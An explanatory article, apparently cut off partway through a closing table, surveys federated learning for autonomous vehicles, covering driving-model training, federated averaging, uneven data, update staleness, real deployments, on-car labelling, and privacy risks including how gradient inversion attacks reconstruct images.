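# Federated learning for autonomous vehicles: privacy, late or uneven model updates, and driving safety

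## How driving models are trained with and without central data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with whoever collected them. A server sends the current model to a set of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and returns only the changed model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and begins the next cycle, called a round. Researchers at Google introduced the method for mobile phones. Engineers have since proposed it for autonomous vehicles. Their cameras record pedestrians, number plates, house fronts and the owner's daily movements, and the raw recordings are far too large to send over a mobile network.

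In the best-documented driving systems, the developer gathers recordings from its cars in a data centre and trains the model there. Federated learning replaces some of these steps and keeps the others.

### What a driving model does

A driving model turns sensor readings into decisions about steering, accelerating and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules that engineers build and tune separately. Perception detects the objects around the car, classifies them and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. When something goes wrong, engineers can check each module's output to find the faulty module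 and repair it.

An end-to-end model uses one network to turn camera images into driving actions. Developers train the whole network at once, so an error in the final action adjusts the layers that process the camera pixels as well as those that choose the path. Tesla rebuilt its Full Self-Driving software this way in version 12, released in 2024. The term has since become looser, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many systems called end-to-end still produce object lists, maps of occupied space and other intermediate results. These systems count as end-to-end because developers train the parts that produce these results to serve the final plan.

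The robotaxi company Waymo uses a mixed design of this kind. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model that takes in camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data and outputs recognised objects, maps and proposed paths, which a separate layer of software in the car then checks. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a stake in this warning, having invested 15 years in the more elaborate approach.

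Federated learning can in principle train any of these models. Much of the automotive research is on object detection and reports a single score, mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. A common rule is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the proportion of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the proportion of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes that trade-off in one number for each class, and mAP is the mean over the classes.

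The score drops by the same amount whether a detector misses a pedestrian 8 metres ahead or one 80 metres away on the far pavement, although the first miss is more dangerous. More broadly, Guan and colleagues argue that detection metrics are only weakly related to planning quality.

### From recording to release

The usual pipeline starts in the car. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes onboard software that saves a recording when something instructive happens, such as emergency braking, a sharp turn or a close encounter. Most driving is uneventful, so it matters a great deal which scenes are selected. The survey proposes scoring each scene by a weighted sum of its physical risk, the current model's uncertainty about it, and its distance from the data already in the training set. The score has to change as the model improves, because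 scenes the model already handles well are less useful for training. Teslarati reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the company's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Tesla's software keeps only the most valuable samples for training.

The car filters and compresses the chosen recordings, removes some identifying detail, and uploads them in order of priority as bandwidth allows. A person or another model then marks where the pedestrians, lanes and signals are. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic models that do most of this labelling in the data centre, followed by quality checks. When a deployed model makes a mistake, the recording is relabelled and used in the next training run. The industry calls this loop the data flywheel.

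Training commonly has two stages, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The model first learns to imitate competent human drivers. Developers then refine it on rare and simulated situations with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a wide safety margin. Waymo trains models too big to run in any car, then distils them by training smaller models to reproduce their output.

The candidate model then has to drive in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying old recordings is a poor substitute because the surrounding traffic doesn't respond to what the car does. In a closed-loop test, other vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves, and the model has to handle the situations that result. A version that passes goes to a few cars first and to the rest later, often as an over-the-air update. Waymo runs this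 cycle across exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes).

With a central dataset, engineers can open a clip on which the model failed, correct its label and run the next version on the same clip. If the clip never leaves the car, they can do none of this, and selection and labelling have to happen in the car.

### How much a car records and how much it can send

Estimates of sensor output vary considerably, mainly because they count different things. *TURBO* (2025), a study of how cars might use cloud computing, estimates from open driving datasets that a single camera produces between 479 megabits and 1.8 gigabits per second. For lidar, *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* (2025) gives an average of 1 megabyte per frame, or about 240 megabits per second at 30 frames a second. The two main radio standards for communication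 between vehicles offer a few tens of megabits per second.

A figure of 20 to 40 terabytes of data per car per day recurs in the federated learning literature, including in *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025). Cherukuri and colleagues also list 20 to 60 megabits per second for cameras, but ten cameras running day and night at 60 megabits per second would produce only about 6.5 terabytes a day. The daily figure probably refers to raw output, and the camera rates to compressed video. Even with any reasonable correction, a car would produce too much data to upload in full. Cherukuri and colleagues cite a rate of about 4 megabits per second per vehicle on a fast 5G network, at which 20 terabytes would take about 463 days to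 upload.

Raw driving data is hard to upload, even from a company's own test cars. Amazon Web Services' *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion* describes a test fleet that produces terabytes of data a day, and describes uploading, storing and processing that data as a formidable challenge. *Analysis of Data Volumes Generated by Automated Vehicles* (Ponso, Bonfitto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much data Europe's automated vehicles would have to send for monitoring and found that current infrastructure could not sustain the upload of raw sensor output.

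Ponso and colleagues also found that processed and annotated data would be several orders of magnitude smaller, small enough to upload in real time. This weakens the argument, often made at the start of federated learning papers, that central training requires too much bandwidth. Central pipelines don't upload everything, so the fair comparison is between sending model updates and sending carefully selected clips. Either may use less bandwidth, depending on the model's size and the number of training rounds. The privacy argument for federated learning is stronger, since even a small selection of clips can show a person's face and front door.

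### One round of federated averaging

The term "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which used phone keyboards and photo albums as its examples. McMahan and colleagues thought the method best suited to problems where real user data are much better than any substitute, where the data are sensitive or are large compared with the model, and where normal use produces the labels. Driving easily meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third. A human driver's steering provides labels for a model that learns to steer, but ordinary driving doesn't produce labels that show where cyclists are in the sensor data.

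Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, is still the standard starting point. At the beginning of a round the server picks some of the available clients and sends each the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client goes through its own data in small batches. After every batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and moves each weight a small step the opposite way. When it has made a fixed number of passes over its data it returns the resulting weights. The server then computes

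w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where wₖ is the model that client k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total over all clients in the round. The result w is the shared model for the next round.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the shared value is 1.00 and three cars take part. Car C comes from a snowy region.

| Car | Images | Share of data | Value returned | Share × value |
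|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| New shared value | | | | 1.09 |

Training on snow lowered car C's weight by 0.60, but the shared value rose by 0.09, leaving it further from car C's result than before the round. The snowy data did have some effect, since the average without car C would have been 1.17. Counting each car equally would have given 0.90. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula is designed to reduce the average error per image across all the cars' images, regardless of whether the remaining errors are scattered or all occur on the same road in winter.

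Car A also influences the outcome by taking more training steps, which the formula does not show. With three passes over the data and batches of 20 images, car A takes 90 small steps in a round and car C takes 15. A client with more data therefore has more opportunity to move its model away from the starting point, in addition to having its result count for more.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two neural networks produces a working network, using two models for reading handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 images. The average was bad when the models had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower error on the full dataset than either model alone. This is why every round begins by sending all clients the same model. Letting clients take many steps between averages reduced the number of rounds by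 a factor of 10 to 100, compared with combining gradients after every step.

Real detectors are many orders of magnitude larger than the example. YOLOv8x, one of the detectors Cherukuri and colleagues trained, has 68 million weights. At four bytes per weight, an update is about 270 megabytes and takes about nine minutes to send at 4 megabits per second. The update contains no images, but gradient inversion can reconstruct training images from it.

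Cherukuri and colleagues also compared federated averaging with central training on three public driving datasets. YOLOv8 reached an mAP of 81.6 with central training and 87.5 with federated averaging on KITTI, 61.4 and 61.5 on BDD100K, and 56.3 and 60.6 on nuScenes. Scattering the data is unlikely to have improved the model, and the training schedule probably explains the difference. The central models made 10 passes over the data, while the federated ones had 10 rounds of three passes each. The simulated cars also ran one after another on a single data-centre processor, and all of them took part in every round. The experiment is decent evidence that averaging can produce a competent detector, but it does not establish that federated training is more accurate or that a fleet of real cars would achieve the same results.

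### Cars, companies and uneven data

The clients in federated learning may be many individual devices, such as cars (cross-device), or a few organisations with large datasets (cross-silo). In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) say cross-silo systems typically have 2 to 100 clients, nearly all of which are available nearly all the time. Cross-device systems may have up to ten billion clients, but only a fraction are reachable at any moment, and Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of those that start a round to drop out. The best-known working systems, such as Google's phone keyboard, are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

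A car maker's fleet only partly fits the cross-device description. Like phones, cars lose coverage and switch off, but the manufacturer can identify each one and sells far fewer cars than there are phones. Several manufacturers pooling what they have learned would be a cross-silo federation, as would one manufacturer that is not allowed to move recordings between countries. Avent and colleagues mention the second case for companies in general.

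There is little evidence that federated learning is actually used in driving. Xu and colleagues list the Chinese car maker XPeng as using it across regions, but they work from public descriptions and caution that their entries are only indicative. Their general diagram of such a system also shows cars uploading valuable recordings to the cloud for "federated and distributed training". This would not be federated learning between cars, because the recordings leave the car. In *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks*, Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues (2026) observe that the large driving models they review all rely on central training.

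Whoever the clients are, their data will differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is a separate draw from the same source. A data centre can approximate this by shuffling its examples, but examples that stay on separate cars can't be shuffled together. One car drives in snow and another in sun, and a delivery van in an old town encounters more cyclists than a motorway commuter does. Such data are non-IID, and car C in the example is the simplest case.

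McMahan and colleagues treat non-IID data and unequal amounts of data as separate properties. Cherukuri and colleagues describe their division of BDD100K among eight simulated vehicles as non-IID, but the clients differ mainly in how much data they have. The largest client has 356,110 labelled cars and 46,279 labelled pedestrians, and the smallest has 5,403 and 665. These amounts differ by a factor of more than 60, yet both clients have about one pedestrian for every eight cars, and the other common classes follow the same pattern. Because the split mostly tests unequal amounts, a good mAP on it is little evidence that the model would work well for a vehicle whose roads look different from the others'.

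### Slow training, fast driving, and two meanings of "stale"

Federated training happens separately from the car's real-time control. The car drives with a finished copy of the model on its own computer, so it brakes just as quickly without a connection to the server. Waymo keeps even its vision-language model, which interprets odd scenes such as a police officer's hand signals, out of real-time control because the model is too slow. Training takes much longer. Avent and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 rounds and 1 to 10 days as typical for a phone model. They stress that phones do not use the half-trained versions for live predictions, and it is essential that cars don't either.

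Training and driving can compete for the same processor. Borazjani and colleagues contrast an electric car at a charging station, which has power, a stable connection and an idle computer, with a moving car, which needs its computer for perception and planning. Training in the parked car avoids the conflict but has to wait until the car parks.

Waiting leads to staleness, which can refer to two different delays. Update staleness is the number of versions by which the shared model has advanced since a client began computing its update. Suppose car C downloads version 10, with the value 1.00, and then loses its connection. By the time its change of −0.60 reaches the server, the shared model is at version 14, so the update has a staleness of four. Car C calculated that change for a value of 1.00, so if the shared value has since fallen to 0.70, applying the same change would overshoot badly.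 This happens mainly with asynchronous aggregation, in which the server merges updates as they arrive.

Deployed-model age is the time since a car's current model was trained. A car still running March software in December has a model at least nine months old, even if it has sent model updates on time every week since. Age depends on how long testing and release take, and on whether the car installs the new model.

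Late updates to the shared model and late installation of new models on cars could both affect braking decisions. If badly merged updates make the shared model worse at recognising a pedestrian half hidden by a snowbank, the next release may detect that pedestrian a few frames later. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres a second, so recognising the pedestrian half a second late adds about 7 metres to the distance it needs to stop. A well-trained but outdated model can cause the same delay if the city has since moved a crossing or a new kind of delivery vehicle has appeared. An mAP score would not directly reveal the lost half-second, because it is calculated from images assessed one at a time. The two problems also need separate remedies, since a better rule for merging late updates does not replace prompt installation of new models.

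## Choosing who takes part, what to train and who labels the data

The first decision in a federated driving project is whether the clients will be data centres or cars. The training algorithm can be the same for both, but the two differ greatly in how much data they hold, how well they are connected, how much computing power they have and how far the server can trust them.

### Data centres or cars

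A single car records a much narrower mixture of roads, drivers and weather than a data centre collects from hundreds of cars. Cherukuri and colleagues tested the effect by dividing KITTI, a fairly small dataset of German streets, evenly among 60 simulated clients. The combined detector reached an mAP of 69.7, compared with at least 82.9 when the data was divided among four clients. When they gave each client five neighbouring portions of the data instead of one, the score rose to 88.1 without any new images. Clients with five times as many images also take five times as many training steps in each pass, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of more data from that of more training, but it does suggest that a car should gather a good number of images before it takes part.

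Most federated methods rely on a device keeping its data and going over it repeatedly, but a car has limited storage and a constant stream of new readings. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, is addressing this problem in *Continuous, active Federated Learning for data streams*, a project that runs until June 2027.

Data centres usually stay connected, but a car may leave network coverage halfway through a round. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) give a test of whether a car can train a model by itself. Its remaining time in coverage, multiplied by its processor speed, must be at least the number of calculations in the required training passes. Its free memory must also hold the model and everything else training needs, which they put at about ten times the model's size.

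A car can pass this test and still have unrepresentative data. *Sense4FL* (2025) selects cars by their likely routes and their chances of completing an upload, so that the data they collect resemble the region's data as closely as possible. It measures this resemblance by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. A fast, well-connected car that never leaves the motorway may be a poor choice by this measure.

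Trust is a different problem in each case. A few companies can sign contracts and know who sent each update, but they may be competitors. A car maker controls the software in its own cars, but it can't guard thousands of vehicles parked in their owners' garages. In both cases, the server normally can't inspect a client's data to see whether its updates will help or harm the model, as Viala Bellander and Ghafir (2023) point out in *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*.

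### NVIDIA's two-client platform

The best-documented working system is cross-silo and belongs to NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops driving software. *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, a post dated 24 October 2024 on NVIDIA's *NVFLARE* page, describes how the company's engineers train models on recordings that stay in different countries. Data-transfer law was one reason for the project. NVIDIA also wanted to avoid seeking separate approval for each country's model, so it aimed for one model that did at least as well as the national ones.

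The platform has two clients and a server, which runs on Amazon's cloud in Japan. The clients are existing training systems that hold large collections of recordings, so no training happens in the cars. NVIDIA (2024) described the purpose in the programme of its FLARE Day event as training on combined data from China and the United States.

NVIDIA's server sends the model to one client, waits for that client to train it, and passes the result to the other client for further training, instead of averaging the two clients' models. NVIDIA chose this method, called cyclic weight transfer, to stop the two clients' updates from pulling the model in conflicting directions. It also removes the weighting by data volume that left the snowy car with so little influence in the earlier example. However, the order matters, because the client that trains last can overwrite some of what the model learned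 from the other. One client also has to wait while the other trains, and a training session can last for days or weeks.

Even with only two clients, training jobs at a client sometimes ended for no apparent reason, and the server then waited indefinitely for a result. The cause, eventually found in the logs, was network outages of 5 to 10 minutes. Engineers added a way to resume after an outage and had no unexplained failures afterwards. Work was also delayed because another organisation managed the private cloud that held the data, so every configuration change needed several approvals. Unnecessary conversions between file formats added further delay by making a 200-megabyte model much larger in transit.

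By the time of the post, the platform had been in production for over a year, and the number of data scientists using it had grown from 2 to about 30. They had trained and released a dozen models, including one that detects traffic lights and signs, one that detects whether other vehicles' doors are open, and one that predicts where other road users will go. NVIDIA states that most of the models have "equivalent or superior metrics" compared with locally trained models, but gives no table of scores. In its one example, the model trained only in the US recognised a road sign as a whole, while the federated model also recognised the numbers 80 and 12 on it.

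The comparison is with models trained on one country's data, so it supports the unsurprising claim that data from other countries help, but doesn't show how much accuracy NVIDIA lost by not pooling the recordings. "Most" also implies that some models did worse, but the post doesn't identify them or say whether any of the dozen models runs in customers' cars.

### What has run on real vehicles

Swedish organisations are working together on the harder version, in which the cars do the training. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* project began in January 2023 with Volvo Cars and Zenseact, a company that develops driving software. It had a budget of about 5.5 million kronor and access to the two companies' development cars. The partners wanted to prepare the technology for training models in vehicles and to work out what computers and storage the next generation of cars would need. The funding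 agency Vinnova's page, also titled *Federated Fleet Learning*, still listed the project as ongoing in March 2026. Vinnova's and AI Sweden's pages both set out goals, but neither reports a model trained on the road.

The published Zenseact results come from recordings. In their master's thesis with Zenseact and AI Sweden, Viala Bellander and Ghafir divided images from the Zenseact Open Dataset among simulated clients. A fleet with a full set of sensors had collected the recordings over two years in 14 European countries. Flower, which makes federated learning software, also lists a lane-detection study that uses the same dataset.

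Volvo's truck business, which is separate from Volvo Cars, has done more work on real vehicles. Vinnova's *FREEPORT* describes a project, completed in August 2025, that installed data-collection systems on test trucks and customers' trucks. In a mine, the partners gave a live demonstration of software that detects unusual energy use, and they used ten onboard devices to monitor slippery roads. These are useful steps towards learning on vehicles, but none involved training a driving model.

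*DREAM*, a newer project led by the Swedish research institute RISE, has 15.8 million kronor in funding and plans to collect a dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles. RISE and Zenseact are also working with NVIDIA's federated learning team until June 2027, and Vinnova's *DART2* (2026) describes that work as cross-silo.

Havers, Papatriantafilou and colleagues (2022) argue that car makers need simulators to compare learning methods cheaply and quickly before trying them on the road. Much of the research is still at the simulation stage. Johansson, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Always Evolving*, reviewed 61 studies and found that 66% relied on simulation and 18%, or about 11 studies, ran on hardware. Their review covers industrial embedded systems and includes reinforcement learning, so the shares for federated driving models could differ. Studies can also use the word "vehicle"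 loosely. The four vehicles in *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning* (2021), a study of steering prediction, were computers, three of them with data-centre graphics processors.

### What a car's computer can train

Cherukuri and colleagues measured in detail what it takes to train a detector. Their study, from September 2025, covers three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and Deformable DETR, a heavier design. They divided KITTI among four simulated cars, BDD100K among eight and nuScenes among four. The processor that the simulated cars shared was an NVIDIA H100, far more powerful than a car's computer. The results for YOLOv8 show the main trade-off:

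| Image size (pixels) | Images per batch | Memory (GiB) | Largest client's time for 10 rounds (seconds) | mAP on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 × 320 | 32 | 7.5 | 468 | 41.2 |
| 640 × 640 | 32 | 23.0 | 936 | 61.5 |
| 960 × 960 | 32 | 49.7 | 1,764 | 66.7 |
| 960 × 960 | 4 | 8.1 | 2,488 | 62.9 |

Xiang and colleagues note that a car may have less than 12 gigabytes of memory available, which rules out the two middle rows. The remaining two need almost the same memory, but large images in small batches score more than 20 points higher than small images in large batches and take five times as long. YOLOv8's weights take up about 270 megabytes, so the ten-times rule for memory gives an estimate of 2.7 gigabytes, but even the smallest images needed nearly three times that. Training also stores intermediate results for every image in the batch, which take more space for larger images.

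Power draw during training ranged from about 250 to 375 watts. At that rate, the 936 seconds in the second row use less than 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which is trivial for an electric car's battery. Time is a bigger obstacle. Xiang and colleagues cite research in which mobile devices trained compact models up to 160 times more slowly than servers. A car that slow would need about 42 hours for the same work, or several nights of parked time. Deformable DETR took more than 72 hours on BDD100K even on the H100, and Cherukuri and colleagues then dropped it from most of their experiments.

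Their accuracy comparison is less informative than their resource measurements, because the federated YOLO models were trained for three times as many passes over the data as the centrally trained ones. They also had no time to repeat the runs, so the difference between 61.4 and 61.5 for YOLOv8 on BDD100K could easily be chance. Asynchronous aggregation did much worse.

Federated averaging outperformed central training in all nine combinations of YOLO version and dataset. It also did better with Deformable DETR, where the federated model was trained for 90 passes and the central one for 50. The difference in training could explain such a consistent lead. Without a central run of 30 passes, which would be a fairer baseline, the study can't show how much accuracy, if any, a developer loses by leaving the data in the cars.

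### Models too large for one car

Researchers now want to use multimodal models for driving, and these are much larger than detectors. One response is to train only a small part of the model. Borazjani and colleagues propose that vehicles fine-tune separate modules, for example to better detect hidden objects by combining several cars' views. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique for this, changes 0.1 to 1% of the weights, according to Xiang and colleagues. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 7 to 70 million, so an update would be no larger than YOLOv8's. The car still has to hold the whole model in memory while it trains.

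FLAD, Xiang and colleagues' system, splits the work among cars, roadside servers and the cloud. The cars train a vision encoder, which condenses camera and lidar data into a set of features. If one car lacks the memory to do this alone, several nearby cars form a chain. The first car runs the encoder's early layers on its own data and sends the intermediate result to the next car, which runs the following layers. Corrections then travel back along the chain. The cars take turns at the head of the chain so that all of them contribute data. A roadside server averages the encoders from its area and runs a language model that turns their features into a path. The cloud combines the encoders from different areas and supplies the language models, which it distills from larger ones.

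The work stays divided between the car and the roadside server while the car is driving. The car sends features to the server, receives points along a path and steers towards them. It therefore needs a working connection to get its next path, which is a serious drawback compared with running a finished model on its own computer. During training, the chain also passes features from one owner's cameras to a stranger's car.

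Xiang and colleagues tested the chain on Jetson boards, small computers made for robots and similar machines. With three boards, each used an average of 3.1 gigabytes of memory, and training ran at 75% of the speed of a single machine with enough memory. The chain recovered from losing a device in 5 seconds, while a complete restart took 50. Data exchange in a two-board chain averaged 22 megabits per second, more than five times the 4 megabits per second that Cherukuri and colleagues cite for a car on 5G.

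The driving results come from a simulator, with data spread over 50 virtual vehicles. Further training in FLAD raised the encoder's accuracy on traffic lights from 79.9% to 92.66%, and the driving score rose by 16%. The encoder had already been trained centrally, and FLAD then trained it on data from particular towns, so the extra training and local data alone may explain the gain, without federation. The best configuration completed only 30.8% of its routes on average. Its reported driving score of 30 is hard to reconcile with its infraction score of 0.38, because the driving score is defined as route completion multiplied by the infraction score.

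### Labelling images that stay in the car

Annotators can't draw boxes on images that never leave the car. Viala Bellander and Ghafir call this the labelling gap. Many studies, including one by Cherukuri and colleagues, avoid it by giving their simulated cars images that people have already labelled.

For some tasks, the drive provides the label. Viala Bellander and Ghafir trained a network to predict a car's path from a single image, using the path the car actually took as the correct answer. They divided 1,635 images among five clients. The lowest average error per coordinate was 1.95 metres with federated training, 2.12 with central training and 2.54 when each client trained alone. Sharing clearly helped clients with so few images. The small advantage over central training is less convincing, since they tested only one sample of the data and all the models showed signs of overfitting.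 In an earlier thesis, the same type of network trained on Zenseact's own data had an error below 1 metre. The recorded paths came from a positioning instrument accurate to one centimetre, which ordinary cars don't carry.

Maps can also provide labels. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Training of 3D Lane Detection with Automatic Labeling Using HD Maps*, projected lanes from a detailed, pre-recorded map into the car's view. Central and federated training on these labels performed about equally well, and partly manual labels gave slightly better models. A current map can provide labels for lanes and other fixed features, but it can't show where pedestrians are.

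Self-supervised learning first trains the network on a task that can be checked without labels, such as recognising that two altered images show the same scene. This teaches the network general visual features, so it then needs relatively few labelled examples to learn detection. DREAM and DART2 both plan to combine self-supervised learning with federated learning, but neither has reported scores yet.

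Semi-supervised learning starts with a small labelled set, often on the server, and uses the model to label the rest. In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data in Smart Cities using Federated Learning* (2020), the vehicles first train on labelled data alone until the model stops improving. Each vehicle then uses that model to label its remaining images and trains on all of them.

Viala Bellander and Ghafir used a stricter variant to find the road surface in images. The model labels a mildly altered copy of an image, and if its average confidence is at least 99%, it is trained to reproduce that label on a heavily distorted copy. They scored the results with the Dice loss, which is 0 when the predicted and true road areas match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap. With 5,100 labelled images the loss was 0.136, and with only 100 it was 0.179. Adding 5,000 unlabelled images to those 100 reduced it to 0.151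 with central training and 0.156 with federated training. In the federated case, the unlabelled images thus reversed about half of the increase in loss caused by having fewer labels. The task was fairly easy, though, because every client had the same 100 labelled images and the unlabelled ones were shuffled and divided evenly among the clients, so no client had an unusual set of roads.

*Closer to Reality* (2025) sets a harder test, in which the server has labelled images and the cars have unlabelled images from different weather or different cities. This makes the model more likely to label images wrongly and then train on its own mistakes. A confidence threshold won't catch all of them. The images in the thesis had 25,600 pixels, so an image with 250 very doubtful pixels could still pass a threshold of 99% average confidence, and a distant bend may be no larger than that. All four of the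 thesis's models had trouble with the left turn in two of the eight example images. The researchers could see this because they had the images, but a developer whose customers' images stay in the cars would need labelled recordings of similar bends from its own test vehicles to find it.

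## Checking what a shared update reveals about people

Keeping recordings in the car makes them harder to label and check. Developers keep them there anyway, mainly to protect privacy. How much this protects privacy depends on what else the car sends and what someone can work out from the updates.

### Whose data are at stake

A car can record anyone inside or near it. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that images from inside and outside the car can include faces and number plates, and that a user's data can also reveal routes, driving habits and behaviour in the cabin. Developers use cabin recordings to train models that monitor the driver, and *SecureDrive-FL* (2026) proposes a protected form of federated learning for this task.

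*What Are Cars Collecting?*, an analysis of 17 carmakers' US privacy policies, found that the companies may collect location, biometric identifiers and cabin audio, and that they frequently leave it to the owner to inform passengers and other drivers. Unlike drivers, who can at least read the policies, pedestrians have no say, even though Streetsblog USA (2023) reported that 52% of the vehicles in one study collected data on the world outside the car, such as pedestrians' movements. The US privacy organisation EPIC warns in *On the Road to Risk* that connected cars pose even greater risks for targets of domestic violence. For someone in hiding, a record of where their car parks overnight could be more dangerous than video because it could reveal where they live.

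### What central collection has exposed

Reuters reported in April 2023 that Tesla employees had shared videos and pictures from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a vehicle. Some staff had a legitimate reason to open such recordings because Tesla employed people to label them for training. Federated learning would have prevented the sharing if the recordings had stayed in the cars. But a company that uses federated learning and still uploads some clips for labelling, or after a crash, has the same risk on a smaller scale.

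In December 2024, *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed that Volkswagen's software company Cariad had left data on about 800,000 electric cars exposed in cloud storage, including precise locations for about 460,000 of them. Federated learning would not have prevented this leak, because a car can keep sending such vehicle records however its driving model is trained.

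A study by Northeastern University and Consumer Reports, released in September 2026, traced many more such flows. *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026) describes how the researchers put 21 cars, one at a time, in a tent that blocks radio signals and connected each to a Wi-Fi access point that logged its outgoing traffic. *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* (James, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 cars contacted at least one third party, and that the destinations included advertising and tracking domains. The Mercedes-Benz EQS, Range Rover and Buick Envista sent no advertising or tracking traffic, so connected cars evidently don't need it to work. Much of the traffic was encrypted, so the study is better evidence of where the data go than of what they contain.

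Smalley (2026) reports in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* that 28 of 30 phone apps for cars sent data to an outside advertising or analytics company. Apps from General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Lincoln shared the vehicle identification number with an email address or location, which lets a data broker link a car to a person. In May 2026 California authorities fined General Motors more than $12 million and ordered it to stop sharing driver data with data brokers and credit reporting agencies for five years.

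Federated training of a driving model would not have stopped carmakers from collecting and sharing vehicle data for other purposes. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024) found that one manufacturer recorded speed about 25 times a second, and that the privacy policies it examined mention advertising, insurance and financing. The Markup (2022) described a trade in movement data in which "vehicle data hubs" take in records from carmakers and sell the results. Many cars also keep a permanent connection for diagnostics, software updates and apps, which buyers can neither control nor monitor, according to a researcher quoted by Northeastern University (2026).

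Federated learning protects little beyond the recordings used for training, and it fails to protect those if someone can recover them from the updates.

### How gradient inversion works

A client's gradient depends on the images it trained on. The server has the same model, so it can compute the gradient that any other image would produce. In gradient inversion, the attacker starts with an image of random noise, computes its gradient and compares this with the gradient the client sent. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer together, and repeats this thousands of times. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, give the objective in its simplest form:

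x̂ = arg min ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖², minimised over x′

Here g is the gradient received, w is the model's weights, L is the model's error, x′ is the attacker's current guess and x̂ is the final reconstruction. Many attacks compare only the directions of the two gradients, using the cosine of the angle between them. They also penalize abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because real photographs are smoother than noise.

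*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of attacks optimisation-based. They need only the update and the model. Generation-based attacks add an image generator, a network that has learned what typical pictures look like, so the attacker searches among plausible images instead of all possible arrangements of pixels. Analytics-based attacks calculate the image directly.

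The direct calculation works for a neuron that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times a number d, and the gradient for the bias is d itself. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.9, and d is 0.5. The client then sends 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives back both pixels exactly. If a second image with the values 0.6 and 0.1 activates the same neuron with the same d, the gradients add up to 0.40, 0.50 and 1.0. Division then gives 0.4 and 0.5, the average of the two images.

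Most vision models don't begin with a layer of such neurons, and clients normally train on many images at once. Analytics-based attacks therefore usually need a dishonest server operator who alters the model before sending it out. The other two families also work for an "honest but curious" server, whose operator follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn about the clients from what they send.

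### What makes an attack succeed or fail

Guo and colleagues tested all three families of attack on small sets of photographs. For optimisation-based attacks, they derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size multiplied by the number of pixels. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels raises the limit sevenfold, as does going from one image to 49. A higher limit doesn't prove that the actual error grows, and the derivation assumes a simple, bowl-shaped search problem, which is rare with neural networks. In the experiments, however, larger batches and larger images led to worse reconstructions. The network also mattered, as an attack on a 50-layer network with a single image did worse than an attack on an 18-layer network with a batch of 64.

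Under federated averaging, the server receives only the combined effect of a client's training steps. Guo and colleagues tested how much this hides, using images of 32 × 32 pixels. The scores below measure the structural similarity between reconstructed and original images, with 1 meaning they are identical.

| Passes over local data | Images per batch | Server simulates the client's training | Server treats the update as one gradient |
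|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
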